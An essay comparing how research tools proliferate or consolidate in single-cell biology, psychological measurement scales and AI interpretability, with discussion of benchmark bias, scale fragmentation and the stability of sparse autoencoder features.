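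Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that concentrated evaluation leaves out research that explains how models work. A higher score may come from more data, a larger model or the new idea, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. He also thinks reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, which puts groups with little computing power at a disadvantage and discourages small experiments. He wants researchers to say what pattern an idea predicts inside a modern model, then design an experiment to look for it. For example, some theorists predicted that very wide networks would behave almost like much simpler linear models early in training, and other researchers confirmed this without a record score.

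Diaz-Rodriguez gives examples but doesn't measure how much good work reviewers turn away. Small experiments can also mislead, as with the optimizers whose advantage shrank in larger models. His proposal is more convincing for research that tests an explanation than for research that claims to speed up training, because an experiment on a small model can disprove a general explanation but can't show that a speed-up will hold in larger models.

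## Single-cell biology: over a thousand tools and two main platforms

Deep learning researchers publish new methods built on libraries that companies maintain. Single-cell biologists also build on shared software, but theirs came mostly from universities and research institutes. More than a thousand analysis tools are available to them, yet most of these biologists seem to work on one of two platforms.

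### From cells to a table of counts

Almost every cell in a person's body carries the same genes, but a nerve cell and a liver cell use different ones. A cell that uses a gene copies it into RNA, so biologists can tell which genes are active by counting RNA copies. Older techniques gave an average for a whole piece of tissue, whereas single-cell RNA sequencing gives a separate count for each cell. In the most common version, a machine encloses each cell in a droplet with a bead, which attaches the same short DNA barcode to every RNA copy from that cell. The laboratory can then sequence all the copies together and use the barcodes to sort them by cell. The first single-cell RNA sequencing study, in 2009, covered a few cells, and some studies now cover millions.

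The result is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis* (Rich, Moses and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual analysis. The biologist first removes damaged cells, as well as genes that hardly any cell uses. She then normalises the counts, because the machine catches more RNA from some cells than from others. Suppose it caught 10,000 copies from one cell, including 20 from a certain gene, and 5,000 from another cell, including 10 from the same gene. She would treat the gene as equally active in both.

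Next she keeps the genes that vary most between cells and compresses them into a smaller set of combined measures (dimensionality reduction). A program links each cell to the cells most like it, then divides the cells into clusters. She looks for marker genes, which are more active in one cluster than in the others, and uses them to decide what type of cell each cluster contains. Some studies need further steps, such as combining samples from different laboratories (integration) or arranging cells along a process like the development of a blood cell (ordering).

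### How many tools, and for which steps

*Exploring the single-cell RNA-seq analysis landscape with the scRNA-tools database* (Zappia, Phipson and Oshlack, 2018) introduced a public catalogue of programs for analysing single-cell RNA-seq data. *Over 1000 tools reveal trends in the single-cell RNA-seq analysis landscape* (Zappia and Theis, 2021) reported that the catalogue held 1,059 programs by September 2021, more than three times as many as in June 2018. Zappia and Theis projected that it would hold more than 3,000 by the end of 2025.

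That projection was probably too high. *Defining and benchmarking open problems in single-cell analysis* reports over 1,700 tools as of February 2024, which means about 22 new tools a month since September 2021, compared with at least 18 a month in the three years before. At 22 a month, the total would have reached about 2,200 by the end of 2025. scRNA-tools' *Tools Table* listed only 1,856 in 2026, but its *FAQs* explain that the volunteers who run the catalogue stopped searching for new tools in May 2024 and now add only those that people submit. The lower count therefore doesn't show that biologists stopped writing tools. scEpiTools, a catalogue for the neighbouring study of the chemical marks and packaging that control genes, grew from 976 tools to 1,038 in the second half of 2025.

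Visualisation is the most common category in scRNA-tools' *Analysis*, followed by dimensionality reduction and clustering. This is partly because a tool can belong to several categories, so a clustering program that also draws a plot counts towards both. Up to 2021, a growing share of new tools did integration or classification (labelling cells automatically), as experiments came to include samples from many places. By then, more than 140 tools did some kind of integration.

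The shares of tools for normalisation and visualisation fell. Zappia and Theis think this may be because the main platforms already did these jobs well enough that developers no longer had to write their own versions. If so, shared software reduced duplication, but developers moved on to other steps and kept publishing.

### Seurat and Scanpy

Seurat, released in 2015, works in the programming language R. Scanpy followed in 2017 for Python users. *Python for gene expression* notes that Scanpy follows much the same sequence of steps as Seurat, and the two have tutorials on the same data.

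Rich and colleagues say that most single-cell analysis takes place on one of these platforms, but they give no count. Ecosyste.ms' *Papers Mentioning Seurat* recorded about 47,000 downloads of Seurat in one month, but downloads include repeat and automatic installations. *Scoping Review* counted the software named in tumour studies that used a related technique, which also records where in the tissue the RNA came from. Seurat was the most common choice for data from Visium, one of the main systems for that technique. None of this evidence gives a share for the whole field, but it is all consistent with a few platforms dominating.

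Published guides also encourage people to work in the same way. Luecken and Theis wrote a best-practice tutorial in 2019, and a larger group led by Heumos published another guide in 2023. In *SingleScan*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) drew on both to sort 1,587 tools by the step each performs. The guides are not independent of the software, though. Fabian Theis is an author of the 2019 tutorial, Scanpy and the 2021 count of tools.

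Researchers who use the same platform can still get different results. Rich and colleagues ran Seurat and Scanpy with their default settings on one dataset of about 10,000 blood cells. Each program selected the genes that varied most, and only 22% of the genes on either list were on both. If each list had 2,000 genes, they would share about 720. Seurat also reported about 50% more marker genes. The two programs' results differed about as much as one program's would if it were given less than 5% of the sequencing data. Matching the settings removed many of the differences but not all, and even two versions of Seurat reported different marker genes. The field has therefore converged on software more than on method, and many users may not know this because they leave the settings alone.

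### How a new method plugs in

Early platforms stored data in incompatible ways. *A single-cell RNA-sequencing training and analysis suite using the Galaxy framework* describes at least three formats in R alone, so that data processed in one suite often could not be used in another. Converting directly between every pair of ten formats takes 90 converters, one for each direction. If everyone agrees on an additional common format, 20 are enough, because each of the ten formats needs only one converter to the common format and one from it.

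Scanpy's format, AnnData, keeps the table of counts together with whatever the analysis adds, such as each cell's sample, its cluster and its links to similar cells. Suppose a student invents a better way to cluster cells. Her program can read the links Scanpy has already computed and write back one new column, giving a cluster for each cell. The user can then carry on in Scanpy. The student doesn't need to write code for filtering or plotting, or get anyone's permission.

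Her program also keeps its own name and paper, so she can reach the platform's users without giving up credit, which the academics who improved BLAST could not do. The common format makes new methods easier to publish and to try. *The scverse project provides a computational ecosystem for single-cell omics data analysis* (Virshup, Bredikhin and colleagues, 2023) reports that hundreds of packages now depend on a core that includes AnnData and Scanpy.

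Converters between R and Python exist too, which probably helps to explain why the field has two main platforms instead of one.

### New methods in their own papers and in other people's

The inventor of a clustering program has much the same reasons to make it look good as the inventor of an optimizer. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, measured the resulting bias in another part of biology, using methods for cleaning up data from a chip that detects chemical marks on DNA.

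Suppose one group introduces method B and reports that it beats method A, and another group later tests its own method C against both. The second group wants C to win but has no reason to prefer B to A, so Buchka and colleagues counted its comparison of A and B as neutral. They found 19 pairs of methods that had been compared both neutrally and in the paper introducing the newer method. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (95%) in the papers that introduced it, but 64% of the 77 neutral comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. If new methods were no better than old ones, they would win about 50%, so there seems to have been some progress, but much less than the inventors reported.

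Inventors are more likely to look for a bug when their own method does badly than when a rival's does. Journals also seldom publish a method that loses its first test, so some published methods won by luck and do worse in the next one. The figures are rough, because Buchka and colleagues recorded which method won but not by how much, and the person reading the papers knew which comparisons were neutral.

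Users also tend to learn more from papers that only compare single-cell methods than from papers that introduce one. *The current landscape and emerging challenges of benchmarking single-cell methods* reviewed 130 comparison papers and 152 that introduced a method. Half of the comparison papers discussed trade-offs between different aspects of a method, such as accuracy and speed, but only 18% of the others did.

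In 2019, Saelens, Cannoodt and colleagues ran one of the largest comparisons, testing 45 of the more than 70 methods for ordering cells on 110 real and 229 synthetic datasets. They judged the methods on accuracy, ease of use and how well they handled large datasets. No method was best throughout, and the right choice depended mainly on the size of the dataset and the shape of the process, for example whether the cells follow a single line or branch into several types. The comparison was not perfectly neutral, since Cannoodt had helped to invent one of the methods. Scanpy's developers reported on the project's news page that their own method, PAGA, had come out best of its kind.

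A comparison like this starts to go out of date as soon as it appears. *Meta-analysis of (single-cell method) benchmarks reveals the need for extensibility and interoperability* reviewed comparisons from 2018 to 2021 and argued for designs that other people can add to. The Open Problems project attempts to provide this, based on the Common Task Framework that DARPA used for speech recognition. Its 2024 preprint covers ten tasks. Contributors can add methods as they appear, so nobody has to organise a fresh study to compare a new program with the old ones. But DARPA required the groups it funded to take its test, while a biologist with a new clustering program can still publish without entering Open Problems.

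### Whether the comparisons narrowed the choice

Ordering is a good place to check whether comparisons reduce the number of methods, because its share of new tools fell more than any other category's up to 2021. Zappia and Theis suggest that good methods may have become established, leaving less need for new ones. They also suggest that people lost their early enthusiasm when they tried the methods on real data. The figures cannot show whether the 2019 comparison made any difference, because they describe one straight-line trend over the whole period. A category's share can also fall even if developers add as many tools to it as before, because other categories may grow faster.

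These figures are also for tools that people wrote, which may be quite different from the tools that people use. In a survey of more than 5,200 papers from 2020 to September 2022, *Annotation of cell types (ACT)* found that about 90% had labelled their cell types by hand. Developers were producing more and more automatic classifiers in those years, but most biologists used none of them. The survey comes from a paper presenting its own labelling tool, which could have biased the result, but such a large majority is unlikely to be a mistake.

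Comparisons may also fail to reach users. *Popularity and performance of bioinformatics software* concluded that the popular programs for testing whether groups of related genes are active together are not necessarily the best. It describes performance studies of these programs as few and uneven, so users not knowing which ones perform best may explain the pattern better than lock-in does.

On this evidence, neutral comparisons have helped people choose methods but have not obviously reduced the number in use. This is partly because comparisons that recommend different methods for different datasets give researchers a reason to keep several. *DANCE*, which ran 32 methods on 21 datasets, likewise found that most did not perform consistently well on all the datasets.

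### Ranking methods when nobody knows the answer

Speech researchers could check a program's output against what the speaker had said, but a biologist who divides 5,000 blood cells into 12 clusters has no correct answer to check against. Another program may find eight clusters, and both results may be reasonable, because one merges closely related cell types that the other separates. The *Closing remarks* in Bioconductor's guide to analysing such data tell readers not to feel too bad about choosing settings subjectively, since much of the work is exploratory.

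Imputation is even harder to test. When the table shows a zero, either the gene was inactive or the machine missed its RNA, and an imputation program guesses which zeros to fill in. A tester can partly check the program by deleting some known counts and seeing whether it restores them. But those counts come from RNA that the machine did catch, so a program that restores them well may still do badly on the zeros already in the table. Taylor-King (2024), in *The duplication crisis*, argues that nobody can ever check these guesses, which is a little too strong given this partial test.

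Researchers can also simulate data, so that they know the right answer from the start. *Access to ground truth at unconstrained size makes simulated data as indispensable* defends this practice, partly because many real datasets are so small that chance can outweigh the differences between methods. It accepts that simulated data are only useful if they reflect the relevant biology. A simulation may also share its assumptions with one of the methods. If it generates cells in round, well-separated groups, a program that looks for such groups will do well, even if real cells don't form them. Interpretability researchers have a similar problem, because they also lack known answers to test their methods against.

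Some tasks have conflicting goals. Integration, for example, should remove differences caused by the laboratory and keep those caused by biology. A program that made every cell look identical would remove all the laboratory differences but also all the biological ones, so how programs rank depends on how much weight the judges give each goal.

The steps also affect one another, and *CellBench* argues that researchers should therefore compare whole sequences of methods as well as individual methods. With five options for each of six steps, there are 15,625 sequences to test.

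### Upkeep and abandoned tools

Taylor-King, who moved from mathematics to computational biology and then co-founded a drug company, says that tools in this field tend to break after a key postdoctoral researcher leaves the laboratory. He blames the way researchers earn credit, but admits that he has no figures.

Zappia and Theis provide indirect evidence. About two thirds of the tools in their 2021 count were missing from the standard software repositories, which make programs easier to install and in some cases check that they are documented and tested. Most of the missing tools were available only on GitHub. Zappia and Theis suspect that many developers meant their code to illustrate a method and never expected others to rely on it. About a fifth of the tools had no clear licence, so nobody else could safely take them over.

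They also tried to estimate how much work had gone into the tools. The 991 GitHub projects in the database had more than 165,000 recorded changes and 29,000 reported issues. At ten minutes each, that comes to about 32,000 hours, or an average of only 32 hours per project. Zappia and Theis convert the total to three and a half person-years, which assumes 24 hours of work a day. At 1,800 working hours a year, it is about 18 person-years. They think the true figure is much higher, since ten minutes is a low guess and a lot of maintenance leaves no such record. But the popular platforms must account for a large part of the work, which leaves less for the other tools.

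The platforms have had more help. In 2019 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative chose both Seurat and Scanpy for its programme for essential scientific software. The developers of Scanpy and several related packages later set up scverse, the project that Virshup and colleagues describe, to maintain the core packages together. They too blamed academic rewards, and complained that even widely used software is often maintained only by its original authors and a few colleagues. Developers from several institutions now share the work, and automatic tests check each new version of a core package. The project's announcement appeared as an article in *Nature Biotechnology*, so its organisers also gained a publication from consolidation.

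scverse's *Blog* announced four more core packages in July 2025. The hundreds of packages outside the core can use its templates and ask for advice, but their own authors still have to keep them working.

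## Psychology: new measurement scales that few others use

Psychologists share fewer tools than single-cell biologists do. They have produced tens of thousands of questionnaires and other tests, and most appear in only one or two studies.

### What a scale measures

A psychological scale is a set of questions whose answers add up to a score. The PHQ-9, a questionnaire about depression, asks how often in the past two weeks someone has had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep. Each answer is worth 0 to 3 points, so the total runs from 0 to 27. Psychologists call the attribute a scale is meant to measure, here depression, a construct. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measurement Matters* points out that we can see how tall the person next to us on the bus is, but not how intelligent or depressed they are. Psychologists therefore have to gather evidence that a scale measures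 its construct, a process they call validation.

Two scales with the same name can measure different things. Suppose two researchers each write a "job satisfaction scale" with four questions, answered from 1 to 5. The first scale covers pay, hours, job security and the commute. The second covers whether the work is interesting and whether people like their colleagues, respect their boss and feel proud of what they do. A nurse who loves her work but earns little scores 9 out of 20 on the first scale and 18 on the second. When her hospital raises her pay, her answer about pay goes from 2 to 5, so her first score rises to 12 while her second stays at 18. The first researcher reports that higher pay increased job satisfaction, and the second reports no effect.

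In *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023) found 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale", 11 called "self-efficacy scale" and 19 called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire". The title refers to a joke that no psychologist wants to use anyone else's measure. Psychologists also make the opposite mistake of giving different names to scales that measure the same thing.

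Someone who later combines the two studies of nurses might average a gain of 3 points with a gain of 0 and report 1.5, which is wrong for both scales. Even studies that name the same established scale may have used different versions of it. Elson and colleagues note that researchers often drop questions, reword them or change the scoring while still citing the original scale. *Measurement Fragmentation as a Threat to Educational and Psychological Science* describes the same problem, using a test of creativity as its example.

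### Counting scales and their users

The American Psychological Association keeps a catalogue of tests, PsycTests, and an index of research, PsycInfo, which records the tests each study used. Elson and colleagues found in PsycInfo that most measures had been used only once or twice. *A Fragmented Field* (Anvari, Alsalti and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, combined two of the association's databases covering the past 30 years. It found that psychologists publish thousands of new constructs and measures each year and show no tendency to agree on which to use. It also found that fragmentation was increasing, whereas Elson and colleagues had described it as roughly constant.

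*Preprocessing APA PsycTests*, which documents how the group prepared the catalogue's data, covers 71,692 records. Many are translations or revisions, but counting each of these together with its original, where the catalogue links the two, only reduces the total to 62,037.

The group also calculated how widely researchers spread their use across these tests. If *p* is a test's share of all recorded uses, the measure is

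*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where the sum runs over all the tests. If researchers used ten tests equally, *D* would be 10. If one test had 90% of the uses and ten others had 1% each, *D* would be only about 1.7, even though there are eleven tests. For psychology as a whole, *D* is 1,626, according to the study's online supplement, *A fragmented field*. It is 919 in personality and social psychology, 671 in the psychology of work, 499 in health and clinical psychology, 429 in educational and developmental psychology, and 132 in cognitive psychology.

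These numbers partly reflect how many topics are studied by psychologists, who have no reason to merge a test of reading ability with a test of jealousy. But the catalogue also holds many tests for the same topic. Depression is the first construct listed in 156 records, anxiety in 143 and job satisfaction in 96.

### Credit for naming something

In *Read my lips*, Bowling, Sessa and colleagues (2026) argue that psychologists who study work have good career reasons to introduce constructs. A paper that introduces one may receive hundreds or thousands of citations, which help its author win promotion and raise the journal's impact factor.

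Their examples are famous papers, and the usual reward is smaller. *The assessment of views on ageing* reviewed about 90 scales on how people see old age and older people. Half of the publications introducing them had 21 citations or fewer, at a median age of 11 years. The mean was 52, but one broad questionnaire about stereotypes had 2,212 citations, nearly half the total. A new scale therefore usually earns a modest number of citations and occasionally a very large number. The review doesn't show how many citations the same authors would have earned by using an existing scale, so we can't tell how much extra credit they got.

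Proposing a new construct also lets a researcher avoid comparison with existing scales. A researcher who offers a better measure of job satisfaction has to explain what is wrong with the old ones, but one who claims to have found a new attitude to work can say that no measure of it exists. Bowling and colleagues give three questions from scales for "transformational", "servant" and "ethical" leadership. The questions are whether a supervisor considers the moral consequences of decisions, whether she holds employees to high ethical standards, and whether she sets an ethical example. Experts can tell these apart, but Bowling and colleagues doubt that most workers would. Workers may answer all three according to how ethical the supervisor seems overall.

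Some duplication has more innocent causes. Around 2000, separate teams introduced "abusive supervision", "workplace incivility" and "social undermining", possibly without knowing of each other's work. Islam adds that the business press and sites like LinkedIn keep supplying new terms, such as "quiet quitting", which researchers may then try to measure.

### Questionnaires are cheap to write

A psychologist can write a dozen questions in an afternoon and give them to a class of students. If the researcher with twelve months to spend could build a tool in two months instead of eight, she would make five findings whether she built a tool or adopted one. Building would also earn her 5 extra units of credit. A questionnaire also needs hardly any of the shared equipment that Collins thought important for agreement.

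A good scale takes much longer, because its author has to test it on several groups of people. But many authors seem to do little of this work. In the PsycTests data, only 60% of questionnaire records mention any evidence of validity. Where the section on validity gives sample sizes, the median is 117 people. These figures probably understate the work, because the catalogue's summaries may leave out some tests. But in the review of ageing scales, too, only 30% of scales came with evidence that they agreed with other measures of the same thing.

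Finding an existing scale can also be harder than writing one. Elson and colleagues attribute this to the size and disorder of the literature, both of which increase with every new scale.

### Why a bad scale rarely fails

Mental health researchers have no equivalent of the transcripts that speech researchers could use to check their programs. Feinstein (2024) notes in *Refining Measurement-Based Care to Improve Behavioral Health Outcomes* that no blood test or X-ray can definitively show whether a treatment for depression has worked.

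Psychologists instead compare scales with each other. According to *Psychological Test Adaptation and Development*, the usual check is whether two tests of the same construct correlate strongly. A new scale therefore counts as valid if it agrees with an old one. If it doesn't, its author may claim that it measures something new, so either result can support a paper.

Random error makes the second claim easier. If reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error, then

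observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If two scales measure exactly the same thing and each has a reliability of 0.7, their true correlation is 1 but their observed correlation is only 0.7. Squaring this gives 0.49, so each scale appears to account for just half of the variation in the other, and the two seem to measure related but different constructs. Bowling and colleagues say that most studies cannot correct for every kind of error. Error can also raise the observed correlation. Someone in a good mood may give cheerful answers to both questionnaires, which makes different constructs look alike.

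A scale can still fail some tests. If a measure of job satisfaction doesn't predict who will resign, employers have a reason to drop it. More than two thirds of the ageing scales came with some evidence that they predicted behaviour, health or something else of interest. But several scales may predict about equally well, and then researchers can't use this test to choose among them.

Single-cell biologists often lack a correct answer too, so that can't be the whole explanation. But their shared platforms save them a lot of work, while a psychologist gains much less by using a colleague's scale. Her statistics software accepts any column of scores, and she can test her hypothesis without anyone else's data. Her choice of scale causes trouble for people who later try to combine her study with others, and they have no say in it. Psychologists seem to want credit for new things about as much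 as the academics who improved BLAST did. But few psychologists had much reason to choose the same tool as their colleagues, whereas the biologists who used BLAST did.

### A defence of many scales

In *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) replied to Elson and colleagues that psychologists often need different scales. A questionnaire written for American adults may not suit children or people in another country. Researchers also disagree about what psychopathy is, and each theory needs a measure that fits it. Using several measures can also make a finding more convincing. Psychologists have written unusually many intelligence tests, and the agreement between their scores is one of the main reasons to believe that the tests measure something real.

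The example of intelligence is a good one, but it depends on researchers having given several tests to the same people. A scale used in only one study can't provide this kind of support. Translation doesn't explain much of the fragmentation either. Elson and colleagues found the same persistent pattern when they counted translations and revisions together with the original scales.

Iliescu and colleagues also argue that scales compete and researchers abandon poor ones when better ones are available. If that were the main process, use should gradually concentrate on the best scales, at least within each subject. Anvari and colleagues found the opposite for psychology as a whole. New subjects could produce this result even if older subjects were settling on a few scales, so a separate count for each construct over time would be a fairer test. Bowling and colleagues take a middle position. They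 think overlapping constructs are useful when a subject is new, provided researchers later compare them and discard the redundant ones. This is close to Zollman's view that variety should be temporary.

### Depression questionnaires

Depression researchers have come closer to sharing their measures. Seven tests had more than 10,000 uses each in the data of Elson and colleagues, and five of them measure depression, alone or with anxiety: the PHQ-9, two versions of the Beck Depression Inventory, the Hamilton scale, and the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale. The other two measure self-esteem and the symptoms of schizophrenia. Researchers concentrated on a handful of depression scales, although the catalogue contains many more.

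One likely reason is that clinical work involves judging individuals. A doctor needs to know whether a score of 15 is high, which requires published scores from many other people, and a new scale has none. A social psychologist who only wants to know whether two scores rise together within her sample doesn't need published scores. People testing a new treatment also want to compare their results with earlier trials, so each trial that uses a scale makes it more useful for the next. This explanation has limits, because Elson and colleagues complain that even popular scales often lack up-to-date norms for the people who take them.

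Routine use in clinics probably contributed less than one might expect. The Meadows Mental Health Policy Institute's *Augmented Intelligence & Measurement-Informed Care* (2025) reports that fewer than 20% of mental health providers regularly use such measures to guide treatment. Questionnaires take up patients' and clinicians' time, and some clinicians trust their own judgment more.

In July 2020, two of the largest funders, the US National Institute of Mental Health and the Wellcome Trust, announced that they would fund work on depression and anxiety only if researchers used four specific measures (Patalay and Fried, *Prescribing measures*). This rule can't explain why the older scales became popular, since the Hamilton scale and the first Beck inventory date from the early 1960s.

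### Should funders choose the scale?

A required questionnaire would make treatments easier to compare, much as a common error rate did for speech recognisers. Krause, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *The challenge of ensuring affordability, sustainability, consistency, and adaptability*, describe inconsistent measures as a cause of wasted research, but concede that every existing measure is flawed and none is a gold standard.

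Patalay and Fried see this as a reason not to require any of these scales. Mad in America's *The Dangers of Standardizing Mental Health Measures* quotes their warning that research could become "conceptually poorer and analytically less robust". If a required questionnaire omits a symptom that matters to teenagers, a treatment that relieves that symptom will look useless in every study that uses the questionnaire. Patalay and Fried want funders to recommend a wider set of measures and check that these work in different settings before requiring them.

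A funder may not notice such a flaw, because there is no correct answer to check the questionnaire against, and a recommendation can spread before the evidence is complete. Barbic (2025), in *Calculating the Risks of “Prescriptive Measurement” versus “Meaningful Measurement” in integrated care*, notes that youth mental health services in several countries are advised to use a distress scale called the K10, although researchers have only partly assessed whether it suits this use. Asking participants to fill in both the required scale and one chosen by the researchers would reduce the danger. It would also let researchers work out how scores on the two correspond, but it would take more of the participants' time.

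Journals could instead make new scales harder to publish. Elson and colleagues propose that authors show, in a separate sample, that a new scale isn't redundant, and that they justify any change to an old one. They also want journals to encourage papers that test commonly used scales, which would give researchers some credit for consolidation. Bowling and colleagues propose a temporary halt to new constructs in work psychology. A halt would block good ideas along with redundant ones, and a journal that refused to take part could attract papers the others rejected.

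Both sides of the argument support an open repository that lists each scale's questions, scoring rules and results. It would make existing scales easier to find and compare, but an author who wants credit for a new scale could still add one. Iliescu and colleagues expect the proposed publication rules to have little effect unless journals and funders enforce them.

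## Interpretability: methods succeed one another before they are compared

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained AI model produces its outputs. They have more often moved to a new kind of method together, whereas psychologists keep adding new scales beside the old ones. Each layer of a language model turns every word it reads into a long list of numbers, called activations, whose meanings no programmer chose. Researchers have tried to explain neural networks with attribution maps, probes and circuit analysis, and since 2023 with sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders had been popular for more than a year before careful comparisons with older methods appeared.

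### Attribution maps, probes and circuits

Much early work avoided the problem by using models that people could read directly, such as decision trees. As neural networks grew, researchers began to ask why a network had made a particular decision (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). To answer this, they can use an attribution map, which scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. For example, some image models recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it, and a good attribution map would highlight the fingers.

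Researchers soon had many ways to compute the scores, including LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. But in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite earlier tests showing that a map can look convincing and still have little to do with the network's calculations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall another criticism, that heatmaps help researchers form hunches but seldom lead to a claim that a test could disprove. These criticisms discredited only some of the maps. People who trace circuits still use similar scores to choose which connections to test, according to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026).

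A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. To test whether a model represents a request as harmful, for example, they record its activations on harmful and harmless requests and check whether a weighted sum of those activations separates the two groups. A probe can succeed even if the model doesn't use the information. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models encode grammatical properties they don't need for their task. This limitation made probes less attractive to people who wanted to know how a model computes its answer. But nobody showed that probes failed to detect what they were trained to detect, and it later proved difficult to outperform them with other methods.

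In circuit analysis, researchers address this weakness by switching off or altering one component at a time and seeing how the output changes, to work out which components do a job together. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that had learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. Neel Nanda and others found that the network used Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves, rather than adding the numbers and subtracting 12 as a person would.

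Circuits were hard to interpret because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as do attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Interventions could also mislead researchers, since the rest of the network partly makes up for a missing component. Researchers therefore looked for better units to analyze. Many still trace circuits, but now between the features that sparse autoencoders find instead of between neurons.

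### How a sparse autoencoder works

One explanation for the confusing neurons is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It learns a dictionary with many more entries than the layer has numbers, and rebuilds each set of activations from only a few entries. In one experiment by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the layer had 2,304 numbers and the dictionary 73,728 entries. In the original version, training minimises

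squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the strengths of the entries used

where λ sets how heavily the training penalises the use of entries.

For example, a layer with two neurons might have a dictionary with three entries: "legal text" at (1, 0), "DNA" at (0, 1) and "French" at (0.6, 0.8). If a word produces the activations (3, 4), the autoencoder can rebuild them exactly from legal text at strength 3 and DNA at strength 4, or from French alone at strength 5. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so training favors French alone. The autoencoder then represents the word with a single concept, even though both neurons were active.

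As a side effect, the penalty makes the autoencoder slightly understate how strong each concept is. For example, lowering French from 5 to 4.95 increases the error by 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005.

Training produces only the directions, and people add labels such as "French" afterwards, often by asking another language model to describe the texts on which an entry is active. Researchers call the entries features. In 2023 two groups, one at the AI company Anthropic, used the method on small transformers and found features for things like DNA sequences and legal terms. Anthropic later applied it to its much larger model Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers at OpenAI applied it to GPT-4. If the features were the model's own concepts, researchers could list them all and check a model for dangerous ones.

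### New variants and what they fixed

Most of the variants published since then change how the autoencoder decides which entries to use. Gated autoencoders choose the entries and measure their strengths separately, to avoid understating them. JumpReLU learns a minimum strength for each entry and ignores anything weaker. TopK drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input, while BatchTopK fixes the total across a batch of inputs.

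Suppose the three strongest entries for one word have strengths of 5, 2 and 0.3, and those for another have 4, 3 and 2.5. TopK with two entries per word keeps 5 and 2 for the first word and 4 and 3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four strongest entries across both words, which are 5 for the first word and 4, 3 and 2.5 for the second. This is better if the second word involves more concepts.

Matryoshka autoencoders address a different flaw, called absorption. An autoencoder may learn one feature for words starting with L and another for the word "lion", but fail to activate the first on "lion". Someone using the first feature to find words starting with L would then miss "lion". Matryoshka training requires progressively larger parts of the dictionary, each containing the previous one, to reconstruct the activations on their own. This helps keep general features active wherever they apply.

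Lamsiyah and colleagues describe many more variants, including AdaptiveK, Top-AFA and Group Bias Adaptation. Several repair a flaw that other people had identified, but it is hard to say which variant is best. BatchTopK rebuilds activations more accurately than TopK, but its results against JumpReLU were mixed when researchers measured how well a language model predicted text using the rebuilt activations.

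On synthetic data with known features, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features when it used 20 entries at a time and 23.4% when it used 50. Group Bias Adaptation recovered all of them when its settings covered the full range of feature frequencies, and 3.9% when they did not. A developer could truthfully report that either variant was far better by choosing the settings, much as the inventor of an optimizer can by choosing the learning rates.

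### Different dictionaries from the same data

An autoencoder starts training from random numbers, which are determined by a value called the seed. If the method found a model's true concepts, the seed should hardly matter. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, but with different seeds. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction. They found that 42% of features were shared in a small language model and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had about 131,000 features.

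Some of the features that appeared in only one run were meaningful. For example, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest feature in the other run responded to a few characters inside longer words. Even with nine runs on the small model, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other dictionaries.

The older autoencoders with a penalty on strength were more stable than TopK. Earlier studies of them, using smaller dictionaries, had found that more than 90% of features recurred. Researchers had adopted TopK partly because it reconstructed activations better for a given number of entries, a comparison that did not measure stability.

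Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Removing the features that almost always reappeared damaged the rebuilt activations far more than removing four times as many unstable features, which mostly responded to punctuation and fragments of words.

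The unstable features also covered roughly the same region of the activations in every run, although they divided it differently. This can happen when a model has no preferred directions within a region. If activations lie evenly around a circle, a dictionary whose features point north, south, east and west describes them exactly as well as one whose features point along the diagonals. On this view, the seed mainly affects how the dictionary divides the region. But a researcher who reports a particular unstable feature may still be describing an effect of the seed rather than a property of the model.

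Researchers have responded with more variants. One group proposed archetypal autoencoders to make dictionaries more consistent. According to *Aligned Training* (2026), which introduces a rival remedy, these autoencoders appeared stable because every run started with the same initial values. Paulo and Belrose describe a similar problem with another group's success in matching features across the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's researchers told them that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed.

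Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores distinguish good dictionaries from poor ones. They fixed some parts of an autoencoder at random values, or let those parts change only slightly, and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well descriptions written by people or programs fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing a model's knowledge.

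In one of the handicapped versions, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, where 1 means identical. This is a looser limit than it seems, because in a layer with thousands of numbers, a direction can meet it and still have a similarity of about 0.6 to a real concept. The results therefore show that whatever normal autoencoders gain from their extra freedom barely raises their scores, not that normal autoencoders learn nothing.

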